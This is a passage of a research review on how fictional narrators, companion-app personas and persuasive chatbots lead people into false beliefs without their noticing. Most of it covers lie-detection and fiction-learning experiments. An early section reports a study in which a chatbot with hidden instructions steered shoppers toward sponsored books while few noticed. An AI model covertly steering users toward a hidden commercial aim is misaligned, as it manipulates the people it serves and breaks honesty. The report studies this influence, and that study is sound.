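# How fictional characters, simulated personas and persuasive chatbots mislead people without their noticing

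## What people can fail to notice, and how they normally check what they are told

People learn most of what they know from other people, but they have always learned some of it from fictional characters and from speakers with hidden aims. A chatbot can now play a fictional character and serve a hidden aim at the same time. Psychologists, communication researchers and philosophers study how readers take false beliefs from stories they know are fiction, how users come to trust programs that imitate people, and how chatbots with hidden purposes change what people think or buy.

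Suppose a ship's doctor in a sea thriller tells the crew that small sips of seawater keep a thirsty person alive longer, which is false. A month after reading the thriller, someone passes the tip on to a friend as fact, with no memory of the book. The doctor is a fictional agent, meaning a character or narrator in a story that the audience knows is fiction.

Suppose a man talks every evening to a companion app. The app presents a simulated persona, a character with a stable name, manner or life story. This one is called Nora, and its life story includes a childhood by a lake. If asked, he would say that Nora is software, but he still apologises for being late and tells Nora things he tells nobody else.

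In an experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose an e-book. Of those whose chatbot had undisclosed instructions to push sponsored titles, 61.2% picked one, compared with 22.4% of those who used a search page. Few people noticed any steering by the chatbot.

Between them, these people can miss four things:

- that a statement is false;
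- that the speaker is a program;
- that the speaker has a hidden aim, which is a goal that steers what the speaker says and that nobody has told the listener about;
- that their own mind has changed.

People can fail to notice some of these four things while noticing others. The shoppers knew that they were talking to a program, and they may not have read any false sentences, since a chatbot can steer people by choosing which true things to mention. They failed to notice its aim, and perhaps also the shift in their own preference. The thriller reader faced no hidden aim. The companion-app user is harder to classify, because he knows what Nora is but fails to act on that knowledge. A remedy for one failure may therefore do nothing for another. For example, a notice that the speaker is an AI would have given the book shoppers no new information, because they already knew it was a program.

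Detection here means noticing an attempt at influence. Researchers measure it by asking people whether they perceived an attempt and where. Someone can correctly identify an attempt and still be wrong about whether it worked, so researchers need to measure detection separately from people's judgment of the effect.

In this report, deception is an attempt to make someone believe something the speaker thinks is false, either by lying or by arranging true statements so that they mislead. Persuasion is any communication that aims to change what someone believes or does, including an honest argument whose purpose is open. A persuasive agent is a person or program whose conversation has that aim. A program's aim is whatever its instructions or training push its output towards, whether or not the program wants anything. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement instead of informing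 it, though philosophers disagree about whether it must also be hidden or intended. Misleading is the loosest of these terms because it can happen without deception or manipulation, as when the thriller's author misled a reader about seawater.

### Does understanding begin with belief?

In the early 1990s the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues argued that people accept a statement in the act of understanding it, and that rejecting it is a later step that takes effort. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) describes a representative experiment. Participants, who expected to learn Hopi words, read sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed shortly by the signal TRUE or FALSE. On some trials the experimenters distracted the participants just as the signal appeared. Later the participants saw the sentences again and judged which were true.

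After a distraction, Gilbert's participants tended to remember false sentences as true. This is the mistake to expect if people accept a sentence when they read it. Missing the label TRUE would then make no difference, but missing the label FALSE would leave them believing a false sentence. If people instead waited to judge a sentence until they saw its label, missing the label should leave them guessing, whether the sentence was true or false.

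Sperber and colleagues doubt that this result reaches very far. Learning that a Monishna is not a star has no consequences, so the participants had no reason to spend effort on the correction. If they had to guess about such a sentence, they might well guess "true" simply because somebody asserted it. In 2005 Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment with statements whose falsity would be informative, such as "Patrick is a good father", and automatic acceptance no longer appeared. Gilbert's effect therefore seems real but narrow. It may still matter a good deal for fiction, because readers often have no reason to care whether a passing remark in a novel is true.

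The communication researcher Timothy Levine defends a different default, which concerns speakers more than sentences. In *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine (2014) argues that people are inclined to trust others and that this inclination is adaptive. He reasons that most communication is honest most of the time, so presuming honesty makes communication efficient, though it leaves people open to occasional deceit. Much of the theory concerns when people abandon this presumption. The experiment about Patrick does not contradict the theory, because someone can withhold belief from a particular sentence and still assume that the speaker is honest.

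But Sperber and colleagues had already raised an objection to Gilbert's account that applies to any default of this type. If people examined what they hear only when circumstances called for it, they could not recognise those circumstances without already paying some attention. The researchers propose that people check a speaker's honesty and competence, and the plausibility of what the speaker says, from the moment they begin to understand it, usually at a low level. They call this epistemic vigilance, and compare it to walking through a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but they also track one another's paths, mostly without awareness, and look harder when someone moves erratically.

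The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. Sperber and colleagues grant that understanding requires a tentative "stance of trust". In their example, Andy objects that champagne is too expensive for a guest, Joan, to bring to dinner, and Barbara answers, "Joan has money." Andy had thought Joan was an underpaid junior academic. To make sense of the reply, he has to take it to mean that Joan can easily afford champagne, which would be relevant to him if true. He interprets the sentence as if he were going to believe it, but he may still decide not to. Sperber and colleagues allow that this tentative trust could make people more likely to accept what they are told, which is roughly what Gilbert observed. Levine and Street reach a similar conclusion in *Lie–truth judgments* about truth-default theory and a rival theory, which holds that people adapt their judgements to whatever information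 is available. The two theories propose very different mechanisms but make many of the same predictions about behaviour.

### What the checks need in order to work

Someone reading a novel or using a chatbot can check what they are told by examining its source or its content, a distinction Sperber and colleagues draw.

A good source has to be competent and also benevolent, meaning that it intends to share what it knows. Both can vary with the topic and the occasion. One may trust Joan on Japanese prints, for example, but less so when she is selling one. Adjusting trust this finely takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions, which they form quickly. In a 2006 study by Willis and Todorov, people judged the trustworthiness of faces they saw for a tenth of a second, and these judgements correlated at .73 with judgements made without a time limit.

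Listeners check the content of what they are told by looking for clashes with what they already believe. Suppose you think that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. Since medical training takes years, you have to either give up your belief about Gil's job or lose some confidence in Lucy. But nobody can compare a new statement with everything they know. On this account, listeners use only the small set of background beliefs that understanding the sentence has already brought to mind, which makes the check easy but imperfect.

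People begin checking what they are told early in life. Infants of 16 months notice when someone misuses a familiar word, two-year-olds often contradict statements they think are false, and three-year-olds prefer informants who are kind and who have been right before. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, uses evidence of this sort in *How Gullible Are We?* (2017) to argue that humans are not strongly gullible. He is opposing a long tradition that stretches from ancient Greece to some contemporary social psychology. He reasons that if listening regularly harmed people, evolution should have made them warier, and experiments suggest that it did. Mercier restated the case in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), stressing that people reject messages that clash with their prior beliefs.

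Mercier may be right about people in general, but even working vigilance does little for the book shopper, who lacks the information it requires. To check a speaker's benevolence, people need some sign of what the speaker wants. Joan's customer knows that Joan is selling, while the shopper has no such information about the chatbot. To check plausibility, people need a prior belief that the message could contradict, and few hold firm beliefs about books they have not read. The same is true of seawater, unless the reader knows some physiology.

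### How well people detect lies

The most direct evidence on checking comes from experiments in which some people lie, others tell the truth, and judges try to tell who is lying. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 documents with 24,483 judges. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They correctly classified 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies. The best group in the collection averaged 73%.

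Seeing the speaker hardly helped judges tell lies from truths. Those who watched video without sound scored close to chance, while those who read a transcript did about as well as those who heard the speaker. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) gives two possible explanations for the poor scores: people rely on the wrong signs, or there are too few good ones. Some of the signs people use do seem unpromising. Across studies, judgements that someone was lying correlated strongly with impressions that the person was incompetent (.59).

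The 54% figure measures how well people judge honesty from a brief performance. It is weak evidence that people are easy to fool in general, or of how vigilant they are over weeks of acquaintance. The typical message lasted 52 seconds and came from a stranger. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which judges knew the speaker, had training or used systematic aids, and only about 12% of the groups had any special incentive to get the answer right. The judges also could not look anything up or wait to see whether the story held up.

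The mix of messages was also unusual, because in most of the studies half of them were lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines this feature using truth-default theory. If, say, 90 of every 100 statements in ordinary life are true, a listener who believes everything will be right 90 times, far more often than the best lie-catchers in the laboratory, but will miss all ten lies.

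In another respect the experiments were easier than real life, because the judges knew there might be lies and, unlike the book shoppers, had the job of finding them. The studies also tested only lies. A chatbot can recommend a sponsored book by describing its real merits without lying, so even someone who could detect every lie would find nothing wrong.

Bond and DePaulo also express their result in standard deviations, which allow comparisons between studies that use different scales. The standard deviation (SD) is the typical spread of answers within a group. For example, people might rate a policy from 0 to 100, with an SD of 20 points. If one group averages 58 after reading a persuasive message and another averages 50 after reading nothing, the effect is 8 points divided by 20, or 0.4 SD. If the answers form the usual bell-shaped curve, the average reader of the message rates the policy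 higher than about 66% of the other group.

The effect for lie detection is about the same size, roughly 0.40 SD. Bond and DePaulo compare it with a survey of 474 research literatures in social psychology, by which 0.20 is small, 0.40 medium and 0.60 large. So the ability looks feeble at 54% correct but is medium-sized by the standards of social psychology. Neither description is wrong, but an effect in SDs measures how far apart two averages are relative to the spread, not whether the gap matters in practice.

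### Knowing that someone is trying to persuade

Besides watching for lies, people learn how advertisers and sales staff operate. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) puts this learning at the centre of how consumers cope with persuasion. Persuasion knowledge includes a person's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them, and their beliefs about what marketers want, which tactics they use, how well those tactics work and whether they are fair. In the model, the persuader (the agent) and the person being persuaded (the target) each pursue goals, and the target can choose to resist, bargain or happily go along.

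Friestad and Wright argue that consumers use what they know about selling attempts to refine their attitudes to both the product and the marketer. Suppose a sales assistant tells a customer that a jacket looks wonderful on him. If he takes the remark at face value, he treats it as evidence about the jacket. Once he recognises flattery as a sales tactic, he can treat it as evidence about the assistant instead, and discount it, ask someone else or buy the jacket anyway.

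*Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis, reports that in most results persuasion knowledge increases coping responses and makes people judge marketers' actions less favourably, although the findings vary considerably. One reason may be that people who have this knowledge do not always use it. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), as summarised in the textbook chapter *Persuasion and attitude change*, hold that a person's inferences about persuasive motives depend on how readily such motives come to mind and how much mental capacity the person has to spare. A customer who is busy working out what to buy may know about sales tactics but not think of them.

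Persuasion knowledge is in effect a learned supplement to the check on benevolence, and it reflects where people learned it. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, still define it in terms of literacy in common marketing tactics and assumptions about marketers' goals. A banner advertisement or a sales counter reminds people to use that knowledge. A recommendation in the middle of a helpful answer may not, and a companion persona's concern for its user resembles friendship more than selling. Readers of a novel have even less reason to use it, since they know that the author is making things up and nobody wrote the line about seawater to sell them anything.

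## How false statements in stories become beliefs about the real world

Psychologists study remarks like the ship's doctor's advice about seawater by planting false facts in stories and testing readers afterwards. *The Representation of Fictional Information* (Gerrig and Prentice, 1991) was among the first systematic studies of this kind. In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, Appel and Richter (2007) used a story in which a radical political group seizes a student called Brad, who learns at the end that his parents and friends staged the kidnapping with the help of an actor. The characters make remarks about the real world, half of them true and half false. Some readers are told that most forms of mental illness are contagious, and others that they are not.

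Gerrig and Prentice then timed readers as they judged whether such statements were true in reality. Readers took longer when the story had contained the false version, which suggests that they had not kept the story entirely apart from their knowledge of the world. A second experiment showed that they still kept some separation, and Gerrig and Prentice concluded that readers form "hybrid representations", which mix with general knowledge but keep some link to the story.

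People can answer slowly and still be correct, so later researchers asked readers ordinary quiz questions and counted how often they repeated the story's mistake.

### From story to quiz answer

Most of these experiments follow a procedure that the psychologist Elizabeth Marsh and her colleagues developed:

1. The researchers choose facts from a published list that records how many people know each one.
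2. They write each fact into a story in one of three forms. In the accurate form, a character wants to cross the Pacific, the world's largest ocean. In the misleading form, he wants to cross the Atlantic, the world's largest ocean. In the neutral form, he wants to cross the world's largest ocean, and nobody names it.
3. They rotate the forms from reader to reader, so that an easy fact does not favour one form.
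4. After the story, readers spend a few minutes on a distracting task, such as putting digits in order, so that the story is no longer fresh in their minds.
5. Readers take a general-knowledge test, which mixes questions about the planted facts with unrelated ones. The instructions tell them to leave a question blank if they do not know the answer.

The neutral form supplies a baseline, since some people think the Atlantic is the largest ocean without any help from a story.

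In three experiments, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, found that readers used stories to answer factual questions, whether the stories were right or wrong and whether the facts were obscure or fairly well known. Reading the stories more than once strengthened the effect. Marsh, Balota and Roediger (2005), in *Learning facts from fiction*, found that false facts in stories also misled healthy older adults. Correct facts helped everyone they tested, including people with mild Alzheimer's disease.

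### When the narrator is unreliable

Three experiments published in *Memory & Cognition* in 2022 tested whether it matters who in the story makes the false statement. In the first, 72 students each read two stories, "The Doctor Game" and "Ocean Voyage", with 12 planted facts in each. One story's narrator seemed responsible and had a good memory, while the other's was forgetful and undependable.

After a misleading statement, students gave the story's wrong answer 36.5% of the time, compared with 4.6% after a neutral one, a rise of about 32 percentage points. Correct answers fell by only about 9 points, from 30.6% to 21.2%, so most of the added false answers must have gone to questions that students would otherwise have left blank or got wrong in some other way. The stories mainly filled gaps in what the students knew, and less often displaced knowledge they had.

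The narrator made a smaller difference. Students repeated 40.6% of the errors from a reliable narrator and 32.3% of those from an unreliable one. They noticed the contrast, rating their trust in the two narrators at 4.83 and 3.61 on a seven-point scale. Almost all of the difference in repeated errors came from the doctor story, where the unreliable narrator was a careless medical student. In the ocean story she was more of an oddball. The researchers suspected that a narrator's expertise matters more than her personality, though two stories are too few to settle that.

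They therefore wrote a new story about expertise alone. Its narrator, Wanda, either had an excellent memory and read all her textbooks, or was absent-minded and tended to leave out or invent details. A full-page introduction invited readers to think about the storyteller. In the third experiment, students read the story on a screen one line at a time, without going back, and then judged statements true or false as quickly as they could.

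| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 72 | 52 | 105 |
| Test | open questions | open questions | true or false, at speed |
| Accepted or repeated the error, credible narrator | 40.6% | 53.4% | 70.9% |
| Accepted or repeated the error, non-credible narrator | 32.3% | 39.4% | 57.6% |
| Same kind of error without a misleading statement | 4.6% (neutral form) | 2.2% (accurate form) | 41.9% (false statements about other facts) |

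The percentages in the third experiment are higher partly because saying "true" to a false statement is easier than producing the wrong answer unaided.

In all three experiments, the narrator's credibility affected how readers responded to false statements but not to accurate ones. In the second, students also answered correctly more often after a misleading statement from the non-credible Wanda (25.1% of the time) than after one from the credible Wanda (13.2%). Some readers who distrusted her evidently fell back on what they already knew. They were checking a speaker's competence, as described in the previous section, even though Wanda was fictional and an author had chosen all her words.

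Distrust of the narrator gave only weak protection. Wanda's errors turned up in 39% of answers even when she had admitted to a poor memory. Few novels make a narrator's failings so plain, so readers may discount unreliable narrators even less outside the laboratory. The test also came soon after the story, and some students may have guessed that the two were connected. The researchers could not tell whether distrust works while people read or only when they answer. In the third experiment, students spent no longer on lines with false facts than on lines with true ones, so their reading times gave no evidence that they had noticed anything wrong.

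### Readers who know the right answer

Knowing the truth does not always protect readers from false statements in stories. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013) asked people general-knowledge questions to find out which facts they already knew. Two weeks later, the same people read stories containing errors such as "Franklin invented the light bulb". Abendroth and Richter (2026) report in *More than true or false* that some participants later gave the story's false answer even though they had known the correct one.

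People accept false statements in stories partly because they often fail to notice that the statements contradict what they know. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer without objecting, although they know that the ark was Noah's. Marsh and Yang (2017) explain this by partial matching: people only roughly compare what they hear with what they know, and accept it if it is close enough. This habit is sensible because everyday speech is full of slips. People notice blatant errors more often. But the Atlantic is also a very large ocean, and Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, note that readers often miss the mistake when it is called the largest, even though they later show that they know the Pacific is larger.

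People can also fail to use knowledge they have. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, participants tended to judge a statement truer when it was easy to process, for example because they had seen it before, even if they knew it was false. The researchers call this failure knowledge neglect. In *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors*, studying the right answers shortly before reading the stories protected participants from learning the stories' errors, but recalling the answers did not.

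Readers do check some of what they read. Abendroth and Richter treat checking for plausibility as a routine part of understanding a text. Some evidence comes from a task in which people only have to say whether a word is spelled correctly. They are slower to say yes when the word makes a sentence false, even though the sentence's truth is irrelevant to the task. Abendroth and Richter used this task with claims on disputed scientific issues. False claims that contradicted people's beliefs slowed them down, but false claims that agreed with their beliefs did not slow them noticeably.

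This fits the view of Sperber and colleagues that listeners compare a statement with whatever background beliefs it brings to mind. Readers who feel strongly about biofuel will notice a claim that contradicts their views. Few people have strong feelings about which ocean is larger, and a sentence about a character's travel plans gives them little reason to think about it.

### Keeping the fact and discounting the source

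Readers who miss a false statement in a story may later give it as an answer on a test. The usual explanation is that people often add facts from stories to their general knowledge without a firm link to the story, just as most people know that Paris is the capital of France but could not say where they learned it. On this account, they later answer a question with whatever comes to mind most easily, and something they read recently comes to mind easily.

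Simple forgetting cannot explain this, however. In the 2003 experiments by Marsh and colleagues, people knew they had used the stories, but reading a story also made them more likely to say they had known the fact before the experiment. This happened even with false answers that people rarely gave unless they had read the story, and so were unlikely to have known beforehand. A reader who remembers the novel but thinks it only repeated something familiar has no reason to doubt the claim on account of its source.

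Marsh, Cantor and Brashier (2016), in *Believing that Humans Swallow Spiders in Their Sleep*, argue that people pick up false beliefs from stories as a side effect of processes that normally support accurate knowledge. If most of what people read is true, adding it to their general knowledge serves them well.

Horton, Rapp and colleagues (2014), in *Amazing Stories*, put correct, false and neutral statements into realistic and unrealistic stories, and found that people used less of the misinformation from the unrealistic ones. A strange setting probably keeps reminding readers where a statement came from, which makes the source easier to recall later. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) describes three mechanisms that usually keep fact and fiction apart: reasoning about whether the content could be real, remembering where it came from, and associating the memory with the idea of fiction.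 All three help readers recognise a dragon as fictional, but a sailor's remark about navigation in an otherwise realistic novel may trigger none of them.

Another explanation is Gilbert's theory that understanding a statement begins with accepting it. Readers absorbed in a story would then fail to reject false statements they had already accepted. In *Fictional Persuasion and the Nature of Belief*, Steglich-Petersen calls this the prevailing explanation among psychologists, but objects that it does not explain why readers come to believe background details more readily than plot events.

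He also considers the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. People rated nuclear war as more likely after seeing a film about one, although they knew the film was fiction. But the heuristic concerns frequencies and probabilities, and would have to be extended to explain beliefs about facts such as the size of an ocean.

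It is also unclear whether stories are a worse source of errors than plain text. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* gives reasons on both sides. Readers absorbed in a story may have less access to what they already know, and so miss errors. But readers following a plot concentrate on how events fit together, and may not retain incidental details at all.

### Does the effect grow or fade?

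If readers forget the source of a claim sooner than the claim itself, a story should become more persuasive with time. Appel and Richter tested this prediction with 81 people, mostly students. Fifty-eight read a German version of "The Kidnapping" that contained eight true claims and eight false ones, such as the claim that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. The other 23 read an unrelated story. Half of the participants rated the claims immediately and half two weeks later.

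Compared with the control group, readers of false claims agreed less with the truth, by 0.34 points on a nine-point scale immediately after reading and by 0.61 points two weeks later. True claims had no reliable effect at either time. Appel and Richter call the increase a sleeper effect. They suggest that readers at first discount the claims because they come from fiction, and that the discount wears off as readers forget the source or stop connecting it with the claims. Under two widely accepted general theories of persuasion, the effect should instead have shrunk, because opinions formed without careful thought fade quickly.

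Appel and Richter's result is less secure than their paper's title suggests. The test that showed growth compared the gap between true and false claims at the two times, and the gap widened partly because scores for true claims rose slightly. The change for false claims alone, 0.27 points, is about one and a half times its standard error, which is too little to rule out chance. Appel and Richter also report that false claims made readers less certain of their opinions at first and that this doubt had gone two weeks later. The figures are consistent with this, but the predicted difference between the two times was not statistically significant.

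Results from the quiz procedure are less dramatic. When Marsh and colleagues tested people again after a week, the stories' influence was strongest for facts that had also come up in the first test. Steglich-Petersen reads their data as showing a weaker effect after the delay, except where an earlier test had helped people to remember. The two experiments may not conflict, because people have to recall an error to repeat it on a quiz, whereas on a rating scale they see the claim and only have to say whether they agree. A reader might well forget the doctor's advice about seawater and still agree with it when someone else mentions it.

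### Warnings, extra time and checking each sentence

In *Learning errors from fiction*, Marsh and Fazio (2006) ran three experiments to test whether it helps to remind people that fiction contains errors. In the first, they warned some students before the stories and others afterwards that fiction writers "often take liberties with certain facts" and that some of the information might be incorrect. According to *Fictional Persuasion, Transparency, and the Aim of Belief* (Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti, 2017), warned students made fewer mistakes on the test overall, but no fewer of the particular errors they had read. They seem to have become more cautious in general without knowing which of their answers to distrust.

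In the second experiment, Marsh and Fazio warned everyone that the stories might contain errors and gave some of them easier texts, written for 12-year-olds instead of 18-year-olds. The easier texts did not reduce the number of errors people repeated, although they should have left more attention for spotting mistakes. Two years later, the same researchers presented the stories more slowly, and people repeated more of the errors. Perhaps they used the extra time to absorb the sentences rather than question them.

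Checking for errors while reading did help. In the third experiment of 2006, students who pressed a key whenever they detected an error later repeated fewer of the errors. Marking every sentence as right or wrong also helped in the study with slower presentation. *The Potential Benefits of Truth Checking as a Learning Activity* (Arcos, Hausman and Storm, 2023) cites four studies from 2006 to 2020 in which checking the truth of statements reduced the learning of misinformation.

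A general warning reminds readers that novels are invented, which they already know. Checking a sentence makes them compare it with what they know, which they rarely do unprompted. But checking cannot help someone who has no relevant knowledge, and hardly anyone would read a novel this way for pleasure. Even noticing an error does not always protect people. Dreyer (2013), in *Research Bulletin*, reports that students in the 2006 study later repeated about 5% of the errors they had identified.

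A less tiresome method may be to have people reflect, before they read, on how susceptible they are to inaccurate information. When Salovich and Rapp asked people to do this in 2020, the errors influenced them less. Unlike the failed warnings, this instruction concerned the readers' own weakness as well as the text. But it is one result against several failures, and the effect of warnings may depend a good deal on their wording.

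### Are these states beliefs?

Someone who writes "Atlantic" on a quiz might not believe it. Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti consider the view that people who report believing such things are mistaking a feeling or an act of imagination for a belief. The argument is that beliefs are normally based on evidence, guide action, fit with a person's other beliefs and respond to new evidence, while attitudes picked up from fiction seem to lack all of these features.

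Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti reply that these standards are too high, because superstitions, prejudices and self-deceptive beliefs fail them too, yet we call all of these beliefs. They also see no good reason to disregard someone's sincere statement that shopping malls are dangerous, especially if the person can defend it with reasons, when avoiding malls is accepted as evidence of the same belief.

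Anna Ichino and Gregory Currie raise a different doubt, that the attitudes may not last. In some experiments readers returned to their earlier opinions within days or hours, so the story may have changed only their mood. Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti answer that a brief attitude can still be a belief, since people can hold a belief and then give it up, sometimes within a single conversation. This seems right, and in Appel and Richter's experiment the attitudes were still present after two weeks.

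Knowledge neglect makes the quiz experiments harder to interpret. Suppose a woman answers "Pacific" in the first test and "Atlantic" after reading the story. She may have changed her mind, or she may still believe the correct answer but have given the one that came to mind first. One quiz answer cannot distinguish these cases. A better test would be whether she would bet on the answer or use it to work something out. The evidence for belief is stronger where readers did not already know the correct answer, and the figures from the narrator study suggest that this was true for most of the false answers.

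The dispute also bears on what belief is. Many philosophers hold that belief by its nature aims at truth. One reason is that people can settle whether to believe something only by asking whether it is true. Nobody can knowingly decide to believe that the Atlantic is the largest ocean because it would be convenient.

Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti argue that beliefs from fiction are a problem for the view that an aim at truth is what makes something a belief. On this view, they reason, truth must have some minimum influence on how every belief forms. It has very little influence on beliefs from fiction, since readers acquire them even after a warning. A minimum low enough to include these beliefs seems too low to explain why truth is all that matters when people deliberate about what to believe, but a minimum high enough to explain that would exclude them.

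One of Steglich-Petersen's three answers is that the experiments show only how these beliefs form. They don't suggest that readers would keep a false belief about the Atlantic after someone showed them an atlas, and giving up a belief because of evidence is also a way of responding to truth. Another answer is that even careful deliberation can be very bad at finding the truth. For example, someone who takes the pattern on a piece of toast as proof that God exists is still trying to settle what is true.

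His remaining answer seems to me the strongest if deliberation is explained by what people are trying to do, not by how well they do it.

The minimum influence of truth on belief then plays no part in explaining deliberation, so it can be low enough to allow for beliefs from fiction. Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti accept that their argument does not refute a related theory, which holds that the mechanisms that form beliefs have the biological function of producing true ones. A mechanism can have a function that it sometimes fails to perform. Steglich-Petersen compares beliefs from fiction to the illusion that a straight stick looks bent in water, which does not show that eyesight evolved for anything other than seeing accurately.

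### Is a reader entitled to believe a novel?

Philosophers also ask when readers should believe what they find in stories. Friend (2014), in *Believing in Stories*, thinks that the experiments threaten even the true beliefs people get from fiction. Novels mix truths with falsehoods, and publishers rarely check them for accuracy, so readers ought to be careful. But the evidence suggests that readers believe some kinds of information at least as readily in fiction as in non-fiction. Steglich-Petersen cites a 1999 study by Prentice and Gerrig in which a text influenced people more when it was labelled fiction than when it was labelled journalism. If readers would have accepted a falsehood just as easily, it looks like luck when they accept a truth.

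Friend answers that reading fiction involves competences, and that a true belief can count as knowledge when it comes from using them. The experiments give this some support. Readers took less misinformation from unrealistic stories and from narrators with bad memories, so they have some competence in telling what to trust. But they still repeated many of the errors, and a competence that fails so often may not be enough for knowledge.

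Stokke (2025), in *Fiction as a defeater*, argues for a stricter conclusion. A defeater is something that takes away a person's justification for a belief. It may be evidence that the belief is false, or it may only weaken the grounds for it, as when someone learns that the teacher who taught them a date was incompetent. Stokke's argument runs as follows:

- Nobody can know something on another's word while they have a defeater that nothing has overcome.
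- Many statements in fiction are made up, and a made-up statement is true only by accident, if at all.
- That a statement appears in a work of fiction therefore weakens the grounds for believing it, even if the author happened to research it carefully.
- So a reader needs further evidence before believing it.

To show why invention matters, Stokke imagines a woman, Sue, who dislikes her boss and tells Bob that the boss moved funds illegally, though she doesn't believe it. The claim happens to be true, so Bob forms a true belief, but he doesn't have knowledge, because Sue would have said the same if the boss had been innocent.

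The argument is against the idea that people can learn from novels just as they learn from what others tell them. That idea requires that novels can contain real assertions, a premise Kathleen Stock and Gregory Currie have defended. They point to statements in fiction that are true, and not by accident. For example, A. S. Byatt's novel *The Children's Book* gives 1884 as the year in which the Fabian Society, a British socialist group, broke away from an earlier organisation. Byatt followed the historical record and would have written 1885 if the record had said so, which makes the sentence as reliable as one in a history book.

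Stokke agrees that the sentence is reliable, but replies that the reader needs some way of knowing this. Some novels about historical figures, such as *Abraham Lincoln, Vampire Hunter*, make up events in their lives. A reader who knew nothing about the Fabians or Byatt's kind of novel would have no grounds for taking the date as fact.

One objection is that the argument would also rule out believing BBC news, since the BBC broadcasts a good deal of drama. Stokke replies that the source of a news report is the news programme, not the whole corporation, and that broadcasters use studio sets and opening music to set the programme apart from their other broadcasts. This answers the objection about the BBC, but it also shows that the argument depends heavily on where one source ends and another begins. A historical novel might contain both researched background and invented scenes, and many readers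 can tell them apart reasonably well.

The best reply to Stokke builds on that ability. Most readers of Byatt or Hilary Mantel know they are reading historical fiction and know roughly what its authors feel free to invent. Stokke grants that such knowledge usually overcomes the defeater, so people very often learn facts from novels. The remaining disagreement is whether this knowledge is extra evidence, as Stokke thinks, or part of the competence that Friend describes. The answer matters for the theory of testimony but makes little difference to what an informed reader may believe.

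*Learning from Fiction* (Currie, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) shows how carefully readers have to distinguish between claims in the same novel. Someone who learns from Mantel's *Bring Up the Bodies* that Anne Boleyn was executed for treason has formed that belief reasonably, because historical novels normally keep to the major events. Someone who concludes that Boleyn was as malign as Mantel's character has much weaker grounds, since the historical record is unclear about her motives and novelists claim the right to speculate about them. Currie and colleagues add that readers can learn from Mantel even if she wasn't telling them anything, just as people can learn that it is raining by seeing someone who is reliable about the weather pick up an umbrella.

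Wieland's *Escaping Fiction* goes further and argues that forming some beliefs from imagination is common, reasonable and even a norm of literary fiction. The experiments do not refute this, because researchers planted plausible errors in the kind of background detail that, according to Ichino and Currie, authors generally prefer to get right. A habit of trusting such details could serve people fairly well with real novels even though it misled them in the experiments.

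The habit is riskier with the doctor's advice about seawater. The conventions of a sea thriller don't guarantee that its medical advice is sound, and an author may want the doctor to be wrong for the sake of the plot. In Stokke's view, the reader needed some other reason to believe the tip before passing it on.

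## How absorption in a story and attachment to its characters change attitudes

Stories can influence people even when no character states a claim that a reader could check. In 1970 the typical Brazilian woman had almost six children, but most of the women in the country's evening soap operas had none. *Stories in Action* (Walsh, Vaida and colleagues, 2023) describes research that used differences in when areas began to receive the network's signal to estimate that the soap operas lowered fertility by about 7%. Roughly a third of the children born in areas with the signal were given the names of soap-opera characters, compared with fewer than a tenth elsewhere. This was not an experiment, and areas that got television early may have differed in other ways. But if the estimate is right, the soap operas influenced viewers' ideas about family size without any explicit argument for smaller families.

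The best-known explanation is transportation, or absorption in a story. The psychologist Richard Gerrig compared a reader to a traveller who goes some distance from home, loses touch with parts of it and comes back somewhat changed. In the theory that grew out of this comparison, absorbed readers focus on the events, picture them and feel strongly about them. They also identify with a character, adopting the character's goals and feeling glad or upset as events help or hinder those goals. This leaves them less able or willing to think of objections, and their attitudes move towards whatever the events imply.

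Suppose the sea thriller also has a harbour inspector who delays the rescue by insisting on the right forms. Nobody in the story says that regulations cause deaths, but a reader who has imagined being in the lifeboat for two hundred pages may finish the book with less patience for inspectors.

### Green and Brock's four experiments

*The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) used "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page true story, in three of its experiments. A psychiatric patient stabs a little girl, Katie, to death while she is at a shopping mall with her older sister Joan. The story comes from a doctor's book about how people die and does not argue for any policy, so Green and Brock asked about beliefs that the events only imply, such as how often stabbings happen and whether psychiatric patients should be allowed out unsupervised.

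Green and Brock measured transportation with 15 statements, including "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", and compared the more absorbed half of the readers with the less absorbed half. Among the 97 students in the first experiment, the more absorbed half rated stabbings as more common, by about 0.4 SD, and thought better of Katie. They also favoured tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, though that difference could have been chance. When Green and Brock combined the three experiments, every belief they measured differed in the direction they had predicted. Some of the measures were poor. For example, the researchers treated two questions about whether the world is just as a single scale, although the answers were only loosely related.

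A correlation like this could arise without persuasion if the story gripped people who already thought malls were dangerous. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students who had given their opinions five to nine weeks before reading. The students' earlier opinions did not predict how absorbed they became, and the more absorbed readers changed their opinions more about psychiatric patients and justice.

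To show that absorption causes attitudes to change, researchers have to raise or lower it themselves. Green and Brock told some readers of the story "Murder at the Mall" to imagine that they were Joan, one of its characters, and others to look for words too hard for a fourth-grader (about ten years old). Neither instruction reliably changed how absorbed readers became. Several of those looking for hard words said they had tried to do the task but got caught up in the story.

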